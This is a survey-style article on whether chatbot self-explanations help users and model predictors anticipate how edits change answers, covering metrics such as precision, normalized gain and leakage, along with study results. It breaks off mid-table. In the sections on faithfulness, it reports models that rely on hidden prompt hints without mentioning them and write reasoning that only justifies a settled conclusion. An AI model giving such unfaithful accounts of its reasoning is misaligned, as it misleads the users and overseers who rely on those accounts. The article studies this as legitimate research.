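# Whether Chatbot Self-Explanations Let Users Predict the Effects of Edits

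## Self-explanations, edits and prediction

A self-explanation is text in which a chatbot gives reasons for its own output. For example, a chatbot might say that a contract clause is unenforceable and, when asked why, write a paragraph of reasons. A reader can use those reasons to predict how the chatbot would answer a slightly different question. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people, test such predictions. They make an edit, ask a person or another model to predict the new output, and then run the chatbot to see what it does. The chatbot is called the target model, and the person or model making the prediction is called the predictor.

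### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes a sequence of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so the input for each new token includes what the model has already written. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

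The pick is usually random, which is why people call it sampling. The model assigns each candidate token *i* a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is a setting called temperature. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, and at a higher one it picks other tokens more often. Suppose that, at the point where the answer begins, "yes" has probability 0.7 and "no" has 0.3. Two runs on the same prompt will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the model writes out its reasoning first, two runs can diverge much earlier, at a single word of the reasoning, and the difference affects everything that follows.

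A user who changes "car" to "sports car" and gets a different answer can't yet tell whether the edit caused it, because the original question might also have produced that answer on a second try. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and different reasons for them. It adds that models can react to changes no human would think relevant, such as a missing comma. A fair test therefore compares several runs of the original with several runs of the edited version, and ideally also tries a few edits that shouldn't matter. Lowering the temperature helps reduce the variation between runs where the provider allows it. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning models, *Thinking Mode*, warns that the interface accepts a temperature setting in that mode but ignores it.

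### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A model can write a self-explanation before or after its answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, define a post-hoc explanation as one the model writes after answering, given both the question and its answer. In a chain of thought, the model first writes its reasoning from the question, then uses both to produce the answer. One line of prompting is enough to get either kind. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, obtained chains of thought with the instruction "Let's think step by step", and post-hoc explanations by asking the model to justify an answer without changing it.

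A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, so it cannot have influenced the answer, though it might still correctly describe what did. A chain of thought is part of the input when the model computes the answer, so it can influence the answer. Chen and colleagues guessed for this reason that chains of thought would be the better guide to a model's behaviour, but their results gave the guess little support.

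One explanation is that a chain of thought can influence the answer but may not. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which the reasoning merely justifies a conclusion the model had already reached. Such reasoning is effectively post-hoc, even though it comes before the answer.

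Even when a model's written reasoning helps produce its answer, it may not explain that answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) compares reasoning tokens to stored state, because the model starts each step afresh and the text carries forward what the next step needs. The closest everyday comparison is probably the scribbles someone makes while doing long multiplication. The calculation depends on them, but they leave out most of what the person was thinking, and a small "1" above a column means little to someone who doesn't know the method. *State over Tokens* goes further, arguing that the ordinary meaning of the words can be incidental to how the model uses them.

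Asking for reasons may also change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a request to explain can affect how accurate a model's predictions are. A user who asks for an explanation up front may therefore get an explanation of a slightly different decision from the one the model would have made otherwise.

### What the user sees of the reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought by default, often a long one. Many chat products show text under a label like "thinking", but that text is often not the chain of thought.

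Technically the reasoning is ordinary output. A blog post of August 2026, *what is reasoning*, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to run. The model emits a special marker to open an "analysis" channel, writes its reasoning there, and then emits another marker to open the final-answer channel. A parser separates the two channels, and whoever runs the model decides what to do with the reasoning.

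The main American laboratories mostly withhold their models' raw chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, says that the readable text is always a summary, produced by a different model from the one the developer called, and that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default, and several may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, says that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens but that developers can opt in to a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that Gemini models generate full thoughts but the interface outputs only summaries, which are off unless the developer turns them on. This doesn't quite match Google's guidance for developers who use Firebase, its app-building platform,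 which says they can view "the full thinking process" in its testing tools, AI Studio and Vertex AI Studio.

DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the chain of thought in a separate field alongside the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model also gets the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process it and mentions that the company's hosted models will not offer it for now.

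A user of a hosted chatbot may be reading a second model's summary of reasoning that was already an incomplete record of how the first model reached its answer. Even a good summary can omit the step that determined the answer. Because another model wrote it, the summary is also not strictly a self-explanation.

### Three kinds of edit

Take a user who asks a chatbot to plan a dinner for six.

A user who asked a chatbot to plan "dinner for six" can change the request to "dinner for six, one of them vegan". The edited request is called a counterfactual. The model starts over and writes a new chain of thought, so its explanation of the first menu helps a reader predict the second only if it contains something that also applies to the new menu, such as "I chose dishes that everyone at the table can eat".

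Researchers can also edit a step in the model's reasoning. Suppose a model planning a menu writes in its chain of thought, "the oven is small, so only one dish can be baked". A researcher changes "one dish" to "three dishes" and lets the model continue from there, leaving the question and earlier steps unchanged. The model may then fill the menu with roasts, correct the inconsistency, or produce the same menu as before because the oven never affected its choice. Researchers use such edits to test whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* credits Lanham and colleagues with probes that include inserting a mistake, which should change the answer if the model is using its reasoning, and paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning, which should leave the answer unchanged.

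The last kind of edit changes some other intermediate object between the question and the answer, such as a user profile or a program. Many chatbots keep a profile of the user. If the profile contains "vegetarian", the user can change this to "eats fish" and ask for the menu again in the same words. If the chatbot wrote code to scale the recipes, the user can change the number of servings in the code and run it.

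How much users need an explanation depends a lot on what they are editing. If the chatbot copies its quantities from the program's output, anyone who can read the program can work out what a change will do. Reading a profile doesn't guarantee this, because the profile is just more text in the model's input and may shape the whole menu or have no effect on it.

Anyone can rephrase a question, but editing a reasoning step is much harder on a hosted model, even for a developer. When Anthropic returns an empty reasoning field, it also sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. If the developer sends both back for the next turn, the server rebuilds the original from the encrypted copy and ignores any text the developer added to the field. Google tells developers who manage the conversation history themselves not to modify its thought blocks. Rewriting a reasoning summary in a chat window wouldn't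 edit the reasoning either, since the model never used the summary. Experiments on reasoning steps are therefore better suited to open-weight models, where the experimenter controls every token.

### Eagles and penguins

Chen and colleagues give an example of how an explanation can guide a reader's predictions. A model is asked "Can eagles fly?", answers "yes", and explains that "all birds can fly". A reader who relies on this explanation will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If the model answers "no", the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction.

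Whether an explanation is true is a separate question from whether it predicts the model's answers. The correct answer about penguins is "no". If a model answered "yes", both its answer and its explanation about birds would be wrong, but the explanation would have let the reader predict the answer.

The reverse case, a true explanation that misleads, is more troublesome because readers cannot detect it from the text. Chen and colleagues found an example in GPT-4. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, the model answered "yes" and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. The facts are correct and the reasoning is sound. A reader would expect another "yes" to the question of whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 answered "no".

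Newer models also give explanations that lead readers to wrong predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. That principle doesn't mention sex, so a reader would predict the same choice if the men and women were swapped. When the researchers swapped them, however, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

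A prediction can fail because the reader and the model differ on a background fact, even if the explanation isn't at fault. To get from eagles to penguins, the reader has to supply the fact that penguins are birds, and the model has to classify them as birds too. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that explains an answer with "omnivores can use chopsticks". A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to answer that pigs can use chopsticks. If the model classifies pigs as something other than omnivores, it will answer "no", which is consistent with its explanation.

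### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

These cases pull apart three properties that are easy to run together.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. The BLT explanation is highly plausible. Plausibility depends partly on the reader, so the same text can convince one person more than another. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation that persuades a layperson with its technical vocabulary, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

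An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation may still make only true statements about the subject. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt. Models frequently based their answers on the hint without mentioning it in their chains of thought. A reader could find every line of that reasoning sensible and still not know that deleting the hint might change the answer.

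Simulatability is how accurately a predictor can guess the model's outputs. It depends on both the predictor and the text, and it is the property that matters most directly to a user about to make an edit.

Researchers disagree about how faithfulness relates to simulatability. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness, because earlier work usually scored faithfulness by training another model to predict outputs from explanations, and simulatability only adds that the predictor must be human. Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the word more strictly, to mean accuracy about the underlying decision process, though whether a language model has any access to that process is disputed. The stricter sense is more useful here because an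 explanation can be accurate about the process without helping anyone predict the model's behaviour, or help with prediction without being accurate.

Chen and colleagues use a model's raw weights as their example of an explanation that is perfectly faithful but that a person can hardly use to predict anything. The weights are the numbers that determine everything the model computes, so they describe its mechanism completely. But the version of GPT-3.5 that Chen and colleagues tested has 175 billion parameters. Reading one per second without a break would take about 5,500 years, and the reader would still have to do the arithmetic. A computer can do the arithmetic, but that is the same as running the model.

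A rule of thumb can help users predict the effects of edits even if it describes nothing that happens inside the model. In one of the tasks that Mayne and colleagues set, models judge whether an employee is likely to leave the company from a short profile that covers salary, department, commute, overtime and other features. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone watches a model work through a few hundred profiles and concludes that it answers "likely to leave" when the person works overtime. If this rule holds for nineteen profiles out of twenty, it is a very good guide to what happens when a user edits "no overtime" to "overtime".

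Explainable AI has built on this idea for years. Methods such as LIME and SHAP fit a small, readable model to the behaviour of a large, opaque one near a particular input. Mayne and colleagues suggest viewing a self-explanation in the same way, as a simple model of a complicated one. The weakness is that the simple model may be accurate only near that input. The model in the example may respond to any sign of a hard working life, and overtime may just have been the most common sign in the profiles the observer saw. Adding a two-hour commute could then change the answer too, which the overtime rule would not predict.

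A predictor without an explanation can still make the obvious guess that an edit will leave the answer the same. Hong and Roth describe a common failure in which models acting as predictors repeat the target model's original answer instead of working out what the edit changes. When the edit doesn't change the answer, that guess is right, and an explanation can't improve on it. High accuracy with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation helped, unless the same predictor does worse without it.

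## How the predictive value of an explanation is measured

Most tests of whether an explanation helps have the predictor guess twice, once without it and once with it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early version with people. Later researchers have mostly kept the structure and used language models as predictors. The steps are:

1. Ask the target model a question *x*, and record its answer *y* and its explanation *e*.
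2. Write one or more edited questions *x′*.
3. Show the predictor *x*, *y* and *x′*, and have it guess the target model's answer to *x′*.
4. Show it the same three things plus *e*, and have it guess again.
5. Run the target model on *x′* and score both guesses against its actual answer.

Suppose the target model reads a patient's profile, answers that he doesn't have heart disease, and explains that exercise causes him no chest pain. A researcher then edits the profile so that exercise does cause chest pain. The explanation makes a switch to "yes" look likely. Without it, the predictor would have to guess how much weight the model gives to that symptom.

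In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, people saw the same items, up to 32 of them, in both rounds. The rounds differed only in the explanations, so the researchers attributed any improvement to the explanations. A person may do better the second time just by thinking about the item again, so this inference is a bit safer when the predictor is a model, which starts afresh each time.

People disagree about what an explanation lets them infer. Chen and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether a monkey would outlive a human and explained its answer by comparing their average lifespans, 20 and 80 years. Some annotators thought they could infer how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it would compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

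The researchers settled on a rule that annotators should judge whether the explanation implies an answer, rely on the explanation wherever it applies, and fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. Agreement between annotators was still limited. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.50 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of background knowledge, and only 0.27 on a task where the model picks the better of two replies.

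### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues ran only the half of the test in which the predictor sees the explanation. For each explanation, they had language models write several edited questions (ten for StrategyQA) that a reader could probably answer from it. They then dropped the questions for which the reader could infer nothing. Call the remaining set $C^*$. Precision is the fraction of $C^*$ on which the reader's guess $h(x')$ matches the model's actual output $o(x')$:

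$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

For example, a model might give the explanation "all birds can fly," and the four edited questions might be whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and bats can fly. The bat question is excluded because the explanation implies nothing about bats. The reader expects the model to answer "yes" to the other three. If it answers "yes" only for sparrows, one of the three predictions is correct, so precision is 1/3.

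Generality measures how varied the questions in $C^*$ are. It is one minus the average similarity α between pairs of them:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

One similarity measure they tried is word overlap. After removing common words, "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one of three distinct words, so α is 1/3. The same holds for the other two pairs of bird questions, which gives a generality of 2/3. An explanation like "humans do not consume meat" should score higher than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions. However, generality was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the predictions.

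A precision score leaves out the edited questions whose answers readers could not infer from the explanation. On StrategyQA, readers could infer an answer for only about 59% of the edited questions, even though the language models that wrote them had seen the explanation.

### Gain and normalized gain

A bigger problem with precision is that it has no baseline. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with this by subtracting the accuracy of a predictor that sees only the question. Mayne and colleagues also show the baseline predictor the model's original answer, as in step 3 above. Writing *A* for accuracy, they define:

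$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} \qquad\qquad \text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations deliver. It is 1 if they make prediction perfect, 0 if they don't change accuracy, and negative if they lower it.

Suppose a predictor guesses the answers to 100 edited questions. It gets 75 right without the explanations and 82 right with them.

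| | Right with explanation | Wrong with explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without explanation | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Wrong without explanation | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

With the explanations, 12 wrong guesses became right and 5 right guesses became wrong, so the gain is 7 points. Without the explanations, 25 guesses were wrong, so the normalized gain is 7/25, or 0.28.

If a reader could infer an answer to all 100 questions, the precision here would be 82%, regardless of how many the predictor got right without explanations. If that baseline were 82, the explanations would have added nothing. If it were 90, they would have made the predictions worse, with a gain of −8 points and a normalized gain of −0.8. With a baseline of 60, they would have been very useful (22 points, or 0.55). The roughly 80% precision that Chen and colleagues reported for yes/no questions is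 compatible with any of these cases.

The gain is also a net figure, so it doesn't show how many right guesses the explanations made wrong. Explanations that corrected all 25 wrong guesses but made 18 right ones wrong would produce the same 7 points, and a user would have much more reason to worry about them. Hase and Potts (2026) therefore track the two effects separately in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They call a chain of thought "actively helpful" when it corrects a wrong guess and "actively harmful" when it makes a right guess wrong.

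A hundred questions is also a small sample. The 83 questions on which both guesses were right or both were wrong don't show whether the explanations help. The other 17 split 12–5, and 17 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 14% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 120–50, which would almost never happen by chance. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of original and edited questions. Normalized gain is especially sensitive to single guesses when the baseline is high. If the predictor already gets 98 out of 100 right, one more correct guess moves the score from 0 to 0.5.

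### Leaked answers

Early tests of written explanations often had the predictor guess the answer to the same question the explanation was about, but explanations tend to reveal that answer. Hase and colleagues say an explanation leaks if a predictor can recover the model's output from the explanation alone. They estimate that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on a task of judging how two sentences relate.

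A good explanation may well state its conclusion, so they don't treat leaking as a fault. They sort the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups, compute the gain within each, and average the two gains with equal weight. If 85 explanations leak and have an average gain of 20 points, and 15 don't leak and have no gain, the plain average is 17 points and the adjusted score is 10.

Testing on an edited question removes the crudest form of leakage, because the predictor has the original answer in both rounds. But information about the new answer can still leak. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Their "edit" replaced the question with a different one about the same passage.

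One such question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed that the model would answer 1890. After reading in a chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. This counts as a corrected guess, but the reasoning nearly answers the new question.

A useful control is to give the predictor an explanation written by a different model. Hong and Roth found that chains of thought from Llama-3-8B raised the predictor's exact-match accuracy by 24.0 points when it was guessing Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it was guessing other models' answers, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to Llama. Mayne and colleagues use a stricter control, in which the substitute explanation must come from a model of a different family that gave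 the same original answer. The target model's own explanations still helped slightly more than the substitutes.

### Which edits to test

An explanation can look good or bad depending on the edits used to test it. Mayne and colleagues criticize several common choices. Changing one feature at a time is too small an edit to show whether the explanation captures how features combine. Inserting random words often produces irrelevant edits. Changing one feature without the others that go with it can produce impossible cases, such as their example of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause at or after 40.

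Edits can also be too remote from the original question. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model concludes that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, 2 grams and 1 gram. The edited question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The predictor can tell from the explanation that the model will compare weights again, but also has to know what weight the model will use for a dollar bill. As with the pigs and chopsticks, a wrong guess may not be due to the explanation.

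Their solution is to take edits from real data. Six of their seven datasets are tables of patients, employees, bank customers and so on, which they turn into short descriptions. The edited version of one row is another row that differs in at most two features, so its combination of features occurs in the data. When they allowed up to three or five differences, the normalized gain fell. This makes sense, because an explanation of one case should be less useful for predicting a more distant one, but it means that scores from tests with different distances aren't comparable.

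Using real rows also has a drawback, because someone using a chatbot can type any edit, and few edits will look like a neighbouring row in a table. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the questions their generators wrote, and suggest that users and developers should decide which edits they care about. In one part of their study, Hase and Potts instead selected for difficulty, keeping only edited questions on which the target model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. This forces the predictor to rely on the model's reasoning, which suits their purpose of training models to write more informative chains of thought. But the resulting accuracy doesn't estimate how often a predictor would be right about ordinary edits.

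### Abstentions and lopsided answers

A predictor may decide it can't tell what the model will answer. Chen and colleagues drop such cases. Hong and Roth, in their earlier study of yes/no questions, let their model predictors decline to guess and count every refusal as a wrong answer. Whether these cases are dropped or counted as wrong can make a large difference to the gain.

In one condition, a GPT-3.5 predictor read GPT-4's chains of thought and guessed its answers to questions with added context. The explanations raised overall accuracy from 60.3% to 81.8%. However, the predictor guessed on 94.8% of questions with explanations, up from 67.4% without them, and its accuracy when it guessed fell slightly, from 89.4% to 86.3%. So the improvement came entirely from guessing more often. If a coin flip had replaced each missing guess, expected accuracy would have risen from 76.6% to 84.4%, a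 gain of about 8 points instead of 21.5. Hong and Roth required their human participants to choose "yes" or "no" every time, so the human and model gains in that study are on different scales.

Accuracy is also misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. Hase and Potts add cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and have the predictor work out what the model would answer without the cue. On multiple-choice exam questions, the training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers 35% of the time, and the held-out test cues changed them 16% of the time. A predictor that always guessed that the cue made no difference would score 65% on the training cues and 84% on the test cues without reading the reasoning.

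They therefore use the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of changes that the predictor correctly predicts, and specificity is the share of non-changes that it correctly predicts. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the two, so always guessing "no change" gives a G-mean of 0 because recall is 0.

Mayne and colleagues balance the correct labels by including both in each set of neighbouring rows. The model's answers may still be unbalanced, because they can differ from the correct ones. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, almost always picked the same class whatever the input. One answer from such a model is enough to predict most of its others, and Qwen3-0.6B's explanations produced the lowest normalized gain of all 18 models. When the researchers used a baseline predictor that saw only the edited question,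 and not the model's original answer, Qwen3-0.6B moved from the bottom of its family to the top.

### The predictor's own ability

A weak predictor has more mistakes for an explanation to correct. Of the five predictors that Mayne and colleagues used, Qwen3-32B had the lowest baseline and rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest and rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, though it was tested on about a sixth as many pairs. The gains are 11.9 and 4.8 points, and the normalized gains are 0.34 and 0.23, so normalizing narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The five predictors ranked the 18 target models in broadly similar orders, so comparisons between target models are more reliable than any single figure for how much explanations help.

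Some of the gain may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. When an edit left the target model's answer unchanged, the predictors wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time without explanations, and between 12% and 20% of the time with them. Hong and Roth observed the opposite tendency, with predictors sticking too closely to the original answer. Mayne and colleagues treat these wrong predictions of change as a reason to trust the accuracy with explanations more than the gap between the two rounds. They could equally be a reason to distrust the baseline. Reporting the score of a rule that always predicts "no change" would be easy and would help show how much of the gain a predictor could get without reading any explanation.

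### A check with explanations for the wrong answer

Chen and colleagues checked that precision can tell good explanations from bad ones by having the model produce some that should be bad, in which it justified the answer it had not chosen. They used only StrategyQA questions that the model normally answered correctly, so each forced explanation defended a wrong answer. Normal explanations scored 83.4% on precision and forced ones 38.2%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions.

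Failing this check would have been alarming, but the check is fairly easy to pass. A forced explanation points the reader towards the opposite of what the model would normally answer, so it should produce many wrong predictions. It is harder to distinguish between two explanations that defend the same answer when one gives the consideration that really mattered and the other gives a plausible substitute. Swapping in another model's explanation for the same answer comes closer to testing this.

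### Random variation in the model's answers

A model's answers and explanations vary from run to run, so Herrewijnen and colleagues object to treating a single run's output as definitive evidence about faithfulness. If a model answers "yes" to an edited question in 70% of runs, "yes" is the best possible prediction, but it will still be scored as wrong in 30% of single-run tests.

A model's answers can vary between runs, so a single changed answer may not be due to the edit. Researchers can therefore run each version of the question many times and compare answer rates. If a model answers "yes" in 18 of 20 runs on the original question and in 6 of 20 on the edited one, the edit has almost certainly changed its behaviour.

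Single runs are also less of a problem when averaged over many questions. Suppose that on yes/no questions the model departs from its usual answer with probability ε, and that these departures have nothing to do with the predictor's guesses. A predictor that matches the usual answer with probability *a* will match a single run with probability

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$$

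The leading ε is the same with and without the explanation, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the measured gain is (1 − 2ε) times the true gain. If ε is 0.1, a true gain of 7 points would be measured as 5.6 points on average. This random variation makes explanations look less useful than they are, but it doesn't create a gain where there is none.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much randomness in two models' answers lowers normalized gain. They ran each model repeatedly on the edited questions and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer. That predictor would reach a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

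Even when researchers repeat the edited question, the explanation still comes from a single run. If the model gives the original answer only occasionally, even an accurate explanation of it may poorly predict what the model usually does. A fuller test would also sample several answers and explanations for the original question, though this would take more computation.

Single-answer scoring also gives no credit for an explanation in which the model admits that it chose arbitrarily. In one dilemma from Mayne and colleagues, both options led to five deaths and five survivors, and GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked one arbitrarily because it had to choose. A predictor who believed this would forecast an even split. Repeated runs could show whether that forecast was right, but a test with one run per question would score it no better than a random guess.

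## Edits to the question: how much explanations help model predictors

### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. In the first, the model answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA, and paid annotators read each explanation and guessed the model's answers to edited questions. In the second, the model picked the better of two replies to a post from the Stanford Human Preference dataset. GPT-4 did the guessing for this task because it agreed with human annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other. The table gives precision as a percentage.

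| Model explaining itself | StrategyQA, chain of thought | StrategyQA, post-hoc | Preferences, chain of thought | Preferences, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

The four StrategyQA figures average about 80%, so about one guess in five was wrong even on questions that the explanation seemed to settle. GPT-4's explanations had higher precision than GPT-3.5's, by 5.5 points on StrategyQA and 6.5 on preferences.

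This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 explained itself better. The researchers had no baseline without explanations, and an annotator who ignored the explanation and answered the edited question correctly would match the more accurate model more often. On the preference task, GPT-4 was predicting its own choices, so it could have scored well by choosing the reply it preferred.

Precision also wasn't higher on the task the models were better at. They answered 75.9% of StrategyQA questions correctly and picked the preferred reply 66.7% of the time, but precision was about 9 points higher on preferences. The two tasks had different predictors, so the size of that gap doesn't mean much, but a model can still be fairly predictable on a task it does badly.

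People rated the plausibility of four explanations for each question, one for each combination of model and method. The most striking result was that, among explanations of the same question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Different people's ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noisy ratings can't account for the whole result. The Casablanca BLT explanation, for example, gives a rater every reason to approve of it but still leads to a wrong guess.

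Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models' behaviour easier to predict. Plausibility may still matter, though. All four explanations were ordinary attempts by capable models, so they may not have differed much in quality. The forced explanations of rejected answers were clearly worse, and they had much lower precision.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 edits

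Mayne and colleagues supplied the missing baseline and used models current in January 2026. They tested 18 models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They drew 7,000 pairs of original and edited questions equally from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars. The two-feature limit on edits applied only to the first six datasets. In the car dilemmas, the two versions of a question had the same types of people but different numbers of each.

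Averaged over the five predictors, explanations improved predictions for every target model, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. These are some of the results:

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
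| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 9.3 | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

For GPT-5.2, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors, but 18% of their predictions were still wrong.

Larger models didn't reliably explain themselves better. Normalized gain rose with size in the Qwen family, but the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly because predictors were better at guessing Opus's answers without explanations. With explanations, their accuracy on the two models was nearly the same. Longer reasoning helped a little for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made no clear difference for GPT-5.2.

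The dataset mattered more than the model. Average normalized gain was 42.8% on the diabetes dataset and only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had a normalized gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas.

The researchers also tried the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of short stories and questions that test for social stereotypes. A language model wrote the edits this time. Normalized gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. These gains are close to the result on the car dilemmas and far below the same models' averages of about 35% on the seven main datasets.

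One likely reason for the better results on profiles is that a profile has about ten named features, so an explanation can cover each one and the direction of its effect. The target model was also prompted to list its most important factors, and the predictors saw that list. Someone who simply asks a chatbot "why?" may get a much less organized answer. The results therefore extend most naturally to structured decisions about cases with a few known features, and much less safely to moral judgments or open questions.

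A good score can also come from correctly predicting bad decisions. On the six datasets with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right 67% of the time and Gemma 3 27B just under half the time, so predictors were often learning to anticipate mistakes.

The models also rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. Explanations improved accuracy by 11.9 points at high confidence, 10.2 at medium and 4.5 at low. The difference between high and medium was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, at 16.8 against 8.9 points. For the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models, high confidence is therefore a weak sign that an explanation will help predict an edit's effect, but the smaller open-weight models had no consistent pattern. The ratings were not a useful guide to correctness, since low-confidence answers were right more often than medium- or high-confidence ones.

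For the Qwen models, whose full chains of thought are available, Mayne and colleagues compared the raw reasoning with the explanation in the reply. The explanation helped the predictor more for every model. It was also shorter, averaging 135 words against 722 for the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the predictor may struggle to find the relevant part of a long chain of thought, and that only the explanation is a response to a direct request for the important factors.

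### Chains of thought and highlighted sentences

Hong and Roth got the opposite ranking in their June 2026 comparison. They had three open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input influenced the output. They used MExGen, which alters pieces of the passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. If removing a sentence makes the answer much less likely, that sentence gets a high score. They then put the top-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template stating that the model mainly relied on it. In another version, GPT-4o mini rewrote the same evidence as a more fluent sentence.

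The table gives the gain in exact match, the increase in the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer word for word after minor clean-up.

| What the predictor read | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
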